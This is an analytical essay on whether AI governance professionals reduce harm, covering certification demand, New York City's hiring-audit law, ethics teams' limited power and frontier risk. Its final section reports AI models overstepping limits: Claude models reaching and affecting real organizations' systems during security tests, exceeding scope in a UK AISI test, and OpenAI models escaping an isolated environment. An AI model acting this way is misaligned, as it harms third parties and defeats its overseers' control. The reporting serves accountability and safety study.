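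The survey can't show that AI governance professionals reduce harm, because it covered budgets, confidence and obstacles, not what happened to the people affected by AI. The report's summary says the data suggests that hiring and empowering senior managers "leads to fewer issues", but a company that can afford senior managers can usually afford better engineers and lawyers too, and a survey taken at one time can't separate their effects. According to the report, the data also doesn't show whether companies set up AI governance committees before or after they began using AI. The case studies show how companies organize the work, but they describe programs that the companies chose to present.

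### Has the predicted demand arrived?

The IAPP expected that hundreds of thousands of AI governance professionals would be needed "in short order". More recent figures don't directly measure that demand. Vanta, which sells compliance software, found in *The AI governance confidence gap* (2026) that there was one AI governance position for every seven positions building AI, but this ratio doesn't give the number of jobs. The recruiter Barclay Simpson found that 57% of the AI governance professionals in its survey worked in consultancies. Many organizations may therefore be hiring consultants to do the work, unless consultants were simply more likely to answer the survey.

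Sales of AIGP training grew quickly at first. The association sold its 10,000th course in October 2024, according to IAPP's *AI governance professionals* (2024), six months after about 200 people sat the first exam. But some buyers never take the exam and others fail it, so there could be far fewer certified people than courses sold. Even 10,000 certified people would be at most 5% of the predicted demand of "hundreds of thousands", if that means at least 200,000.

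White's *Caitlyn Tobey receives the IAPP's 100,000th certification* reports that the IAPP has since passed 100,000 certifications of all kinds. Most are in privacy, and one person can hold several. Tobey has five. Counting only AIGP holders would miss people who train elsewhere. Maundrill's *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (2026) reports that ISACA was adding its own AI governance credential in October 2026.

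Whether the IAPP was right depends heavily on who counts as a professional. If everyone with AI governance tasks counts, including the retailer's lawyer and engineer, the prediction may already be true. At 9.8 such people per organization, it would take only about 20,000 organizations to reach 200,000. But a new profession would need jobs for people who mainly do AI governance, and there is no comparable evidence that hundreds of thousands of those jobs exist.

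### AI agents in governance work

AI may also change how many people the work needs. Casovan wrote after the April 2026 summit that many of her discussions there had touched on using AI in governance. People wanted to know when AI agents review better than humans, how to train the agents, and what governance professionals must learn to use them. She said the conference had produced more questions than best practices, but she expected examples of professionals working alongside "agentic digital governance professionals" to appear, probably before the 2027 summit.

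An agent could do some of the retailer's tasks well. It could read every vendor's release notes, which no human at the company had time to do, and so catch the update on the first day. It could also draft the harm assessment and generate thousands of test conversations. SFIA's rule about separation would still apply. If the reviewing agent and the customer service agent ran on the same model, both might miss the same problems, and a clean report from one about the other would be less reliable than it seemed.

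Casovan wrote in her December column that people should stay in the loop throughout an AI system's life. Agents could still do much of the preparation, but a company would then need fewer people to fill in assessments and would depend more on those who can tell when a well-written assessment is wrong. Junior staff have often learned to do that by writing assessments themselves, so a profession that hands the drafting to agents will have to train them another way.

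## Does this work reduce serious AI risks or mainly produce paperwork?

Even an accurate assessment protects nobody if the company files it and changes nothing. The critics who raise this problem mostly write about corporate AI governance in general and are not replying to Casovan or the IAPP, but their objections also apply to the profession that Casovan and the IAPP want to build.

### Do completed forms change anything?

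A company can record that a review took place more easily than it can record whether the review was any good. The company usually wants to use the system it is reviewing, so its managers have a reason to prefer a favorable answer. Trained staff could even make things worse, because a polished assessment is more likely than a clumsy one to satisfy a regulator or a judge. The result would be the symbolic compliance that Edelman found in employment law.

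*AI governance beyond compliance*, a 2026 article by Ravindra on the IAPP's site, describes a subtler way that governance can become paperwork. Companies can document their controls, committees and audit trails, but they can't easily document whether employees still feel able to disagree with a system. Staff may keep formally approving its recommendations long after they have stopped questioning them. A record that a human approved every decision would then be accurate but nearly worthless as evidence of oversight. The IAPP published the article as a contributed opinion, not as its own view.

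Casovan has also warned against reducing governance to paperwork. She told AdExchanger that governance professionals have a chance to treat the work as more than "a check-the-box exercise". Casovan (2026), in *AI governance has officially been woven into the IAPP Global Summit*, included "don't do compliance for compliance sake" in her summary of the advice she heard at the April conference.

She recognizes the danger, but warning about it doesn't prevent it. A better reply is that a form can prompt a closer review. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology workers who doubted that a checklist would fix a product but said it could alert expert reviewers, who would then question the product team in more depth. A form also leaves a record that an outsider can check later. Both benefits depend on a capable reader and some consequence for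 a bad answer, which were both weak in New York City.

### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. US employment law has a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 has complied, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

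The employer also has a lot of control over whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching for these documents in the autumn of 2023, as a determined applicant might. The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants across 391 employers.

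The other employers did not necessarily break the law. One without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might be withholding a bad result. Outsiders can't tell which, so the researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample leaned toward employers of Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

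The results that employers did publish look too good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market score below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer might reasonably risk a fine of up to $1,500 a day rather than publish evidence for a discrimination lawsuit.

At least one employer did change its conduct. It told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. This protected New York applicants from any bias in the tools but did not remove that bias.

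Enforcement did not make up for the law's design. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the New York State Comptroller's review of the first two years of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). DCWP reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

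In testimony on another bill, DCWP had meanwhile said that it had not received a significant number of complaints and would keep to an "education-first approach". But when the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), DCWP had not checked whether its complaint system was picking up these cases.

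New York's experience supports the checklist objection, because the law created work for auditors but nobody can tell whether it reduced discrimination. The experience also supports Casovan's premise that rules depend on the people who apply them, since one set of reviewers found one problem and another found 17 in the same documents. But the shortage of capable reviewers that the Comptroller exposed was in the regulator's office. A trained professional working for an employer could have explained that a tool needed an audit, or could have advised the employer on how to describe its hiring process to avoid one.

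A law that forbids the harm itself gives that professional more leverage. Since January 2026, Illinois has made it a civil rights violation to use AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory. An employee there who finds a ratio of 0.7 can tell the boss that the company may be breaking the law, not just that it must publish the number. From October 2027, Connecticut courts may consider an employer's testing when they judge a discrimination claim, though the state won't require bias audits. That should encourage testing, provided judges ask what the employer did about the results.

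DCWP has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Employers would find it harder to satisfy those checks with a document alone.

### Can governance staff stop a product?

Even a careful reviewer who finds a serious problem may be unable to do much about it. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom had worked on responsible AI, mostly at large technology companies. The interviewees' colleagues were generally friendly, but product managers controlled the time and money, and executives rewarded launches, revenue and user numbers. Ethics staff often saw a product only after engineers had trained the model, when any serious change would delay the launch.

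They relied on persuasion instead. One of them avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make "a better product". Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships that persuasion depended on, and one intern's team had three bosses in three months. Speaking up could also be risky. A man the researchers call Dave had started the AI ethics work at his company, but left because he expected to end up as a whistleblower with no protection.

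Twenty-five interviews can't show how common these problems are, and many people declined to take part, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The study also predates the AIGP. But two critics described similar problems in late 2025.

Ravit Dotan, who runs an AI ethics consultancy, argues that companies often know what they should do but put ethics in separate teams without power or resources. In The Road to Accountable AI's *Ravit Dotan* (2025), she adds that incentives discourage engineers from raising concerns. She was also a 2024 member of the board that develops the AIGP exam (IAPP, *Ravit Dotan*), so she is not an opponent of training.

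Trey Causey, formerly head of responsible AI at the job site Indeed, thinks the field is partly to blame for its own weakness. In *Responsible AI is dying. Long live responsible AI*, Causey (2025) gives the impression, without a count, that companies have cut responsible AI teams unusually deeply. One cause Causey gives is that only the field's failures are visible. Everyone notices a delayed launch, but nobody notices the lawsuit a team prevents by removing a bias before launch. The other causes are too little technical skill and a mandate too broad for any team to fulfill.

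Both critics were talking about corporate AI ethics in general, not about Casovan's proposal.

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account months earlier without telling the police. In CIVICUS Lens' *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), the researcher Caio Machado writes that plaintiffs suing the company allege some staff recommended alerting the police and company leaders overruled them. OpenAI maintains that the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral at the time. If the allegation is true, better training for those staff would have made no difference, because they had already reached the right conclusion.

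The best reply to the power objection is that companies can build authority into the job, and that skill helps people earn it. In *The Road to Accountable AI*, Werbach reports Causey's view that responsible AI teams need deep technical competence to build solutions and win engineers' respect. At Indeed, Causey's team worked with legal and product staff before analyzing a system for bias. Casovan also wants governance staff to understand technical evaluation, so Causey's criticism is close to her proposal on this point.

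Dotan's remedy is less favorable to a new profession, because she wants responsible AI to be part of everyone's ordinary work and not a separate compliance exercise. But teams still need someone to consult. When ethics staff gave engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers wanted to know what score to aim for, and there was often no clear answer. A specialist can help a team reason about that, but probably not if they get involved only a week before launch.

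Some companies in Ali's study dealt with the timing by requiring an impact assessment at the start of development and sending sensitive uses to a committee. In Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), Ali recommends these early reviews and formal authority to require fixes before release. Some interviewees suggested bonuses for teams that make a product less biased or cancel one with a serious problem. Ali also warns that product teams could turn the reviews into box-checking by agreeing to the easy steps and ignoring the hard ones.

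Other protections would help in more limited ways. Reporting directly to the board would stop managers whose bonuses depend on the launch from blocking a warning, but a board that wants to go ahead could still ignore it. A separate budget would let governance staff run a fairness test without asking the product team to pay for it, which some of Ali's interviewees had to do, but managers could still ignore the result. Legal protection would have addressed Dave's fear, and it is most useful when an outside authority can act on what an employee reports.

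The GDPR gives data protection officers versions of all three, but no veto. A company could go further by requiring the governance team's approval before release, and a signed explanation from any executive who overrules the team. Executives could still launch a bad product, but they couldn't later claim that nobody had warned them. A certificate doesn't confer any of these powers. A profession could campaign for them, but employers or lawmakers would have to grant them.

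### Does the work reach the most dangerous systems?

Even a governance manager with a veto can block only what their employer does. Most organizations that need such managers deploy AI rather than develop it, whereas some of the gravest risks arise mainly at the few companies that develop frontier AI. One is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it. Another is catastrophic misuse, such as someone using a model to help build a biological weapon.

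A hospital can refuse to buy a model or limit what the model can do on its network, but it can't retrain the model or inspect how the developer uses it before release. Careful purchasing also won't stop a terrorist from using the same model elsewhere. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The built-in guardrails, which were the developers' responsibility, failed, and the office obtained what it called "verified, feasible attacks" that would harm national security and the economy.

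Zweifel-Keegan, who heads the IAPP's Washington office, describes how policy on frontier AI is changing in a December 2026 column for *A view from DC*. California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois treat a model as a product that someone can review at set points, especially before release. Newer proposals focus on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, warned in November that public evidence could not rule out progress so fast that people could no longer understand and respond to the risks.

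Such risks could arise inside an AI company before any customer has access to the model. A bill in the House of Representatives would therefore require quarterly reports on how far companies have automated their research and how much humans oversee it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed risk assessments during training and internal use, evaluators embedded in AI companies, and testing by the government or licensed bodies with the power to block a model. He also wants a 60- to 90-day limit on using a new frontier model to improve its successors.

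Casovan's own column, published two days before Zweifel-Keegan's, is conciliatory. She observes that discussion in the United States, especially on the coasts, centers on catastrophic risk, while other regions pay more attention to systems already in use. She describes taking part in a Brussels panel on AI assurance that distinguished "catastrophic" from "high-risk" AI. The panel recognized that both matter, but there was concern that fear of catastrophe could overshadow current problems. Casovan looks for a middle ground in both camps' belief that people must stay central to developing and checking AI.

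This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks that only catastrophic risk deserves attention. An applicant wrongly rejected by hiring software suffers real harm, and frontier research may do nothing about it. Deployers can also limit the damage a dangerous model does within their own organizations, for example by denying an AI agent access to systems it doesn't need. But governance work in these organizations has less in common with frontier safety work than Casovan suggests. Auditing a bank's lending model and testing whether a frontier model would evade its developer's controls both keep people involved. They require different skills and very different access, though, so training more auditors does not produce more people who can test frontier models.

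The newer proposals would create governance jobs more directly concerned with the risks of frontier AI, such as writing and checking the quarterly reports. California already plans to regulate AI auditors. AI governance professionals could do some of this work, especially checking whether a developer followed its own procedures.

### When Claude entered real systems

Four incidents at Anthropic give a sense of how much such procedural checks could achieve. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth. The same outside partner had built all four tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation with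 no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

Ordinary process review might have caught the faulty setup, which is a separate issue from what the models did. A reviewer could have required someone to confirm that the test environment was isolated before each series of tests, and could have asked the partner for proof. Simmons (2026), in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, reports that security experts drew a similar lesson. Applying the incidents to AI governance in this way is an interpretation, not Casovan's own argument.

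Better records might also have helped. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but missed a set containing the fourth incident. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Casovan's advice to start by finding out where an organization uses AI also applies to a developer's own tests.

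The models' behavior is a harder problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. One was motivated reasoning, or finding grounds for a conclusion that suits the task. The other was a willingness to take harmful actions to reach a narrow goal.

A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shows why fixing the setup is not enough. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so there was no accidental connection for a reviewer to find. The institute asked the model to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations.

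A reviewer could still have questioned whether the test needed internet access, and the institute no longer provides it as standard. But many useful AI agents need the internet, so developers can't rely on keeping them offline. Even deliberate isolation can fail. OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. Researchers have to find out why models behave this way, change the training and test whether the change worked. A governance professional can insist on seeing the results and argue against release if they are poor, but can't supply the technical solution.

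The investigation that followed is closer to the independent audits Casovan supports. Anthropic agreed to let METR examine the incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred. It also let its employees share confidential information with METR. An auditor with an AIGP certificate but no such access would have to rely largely on what Anthropic chose to publish.
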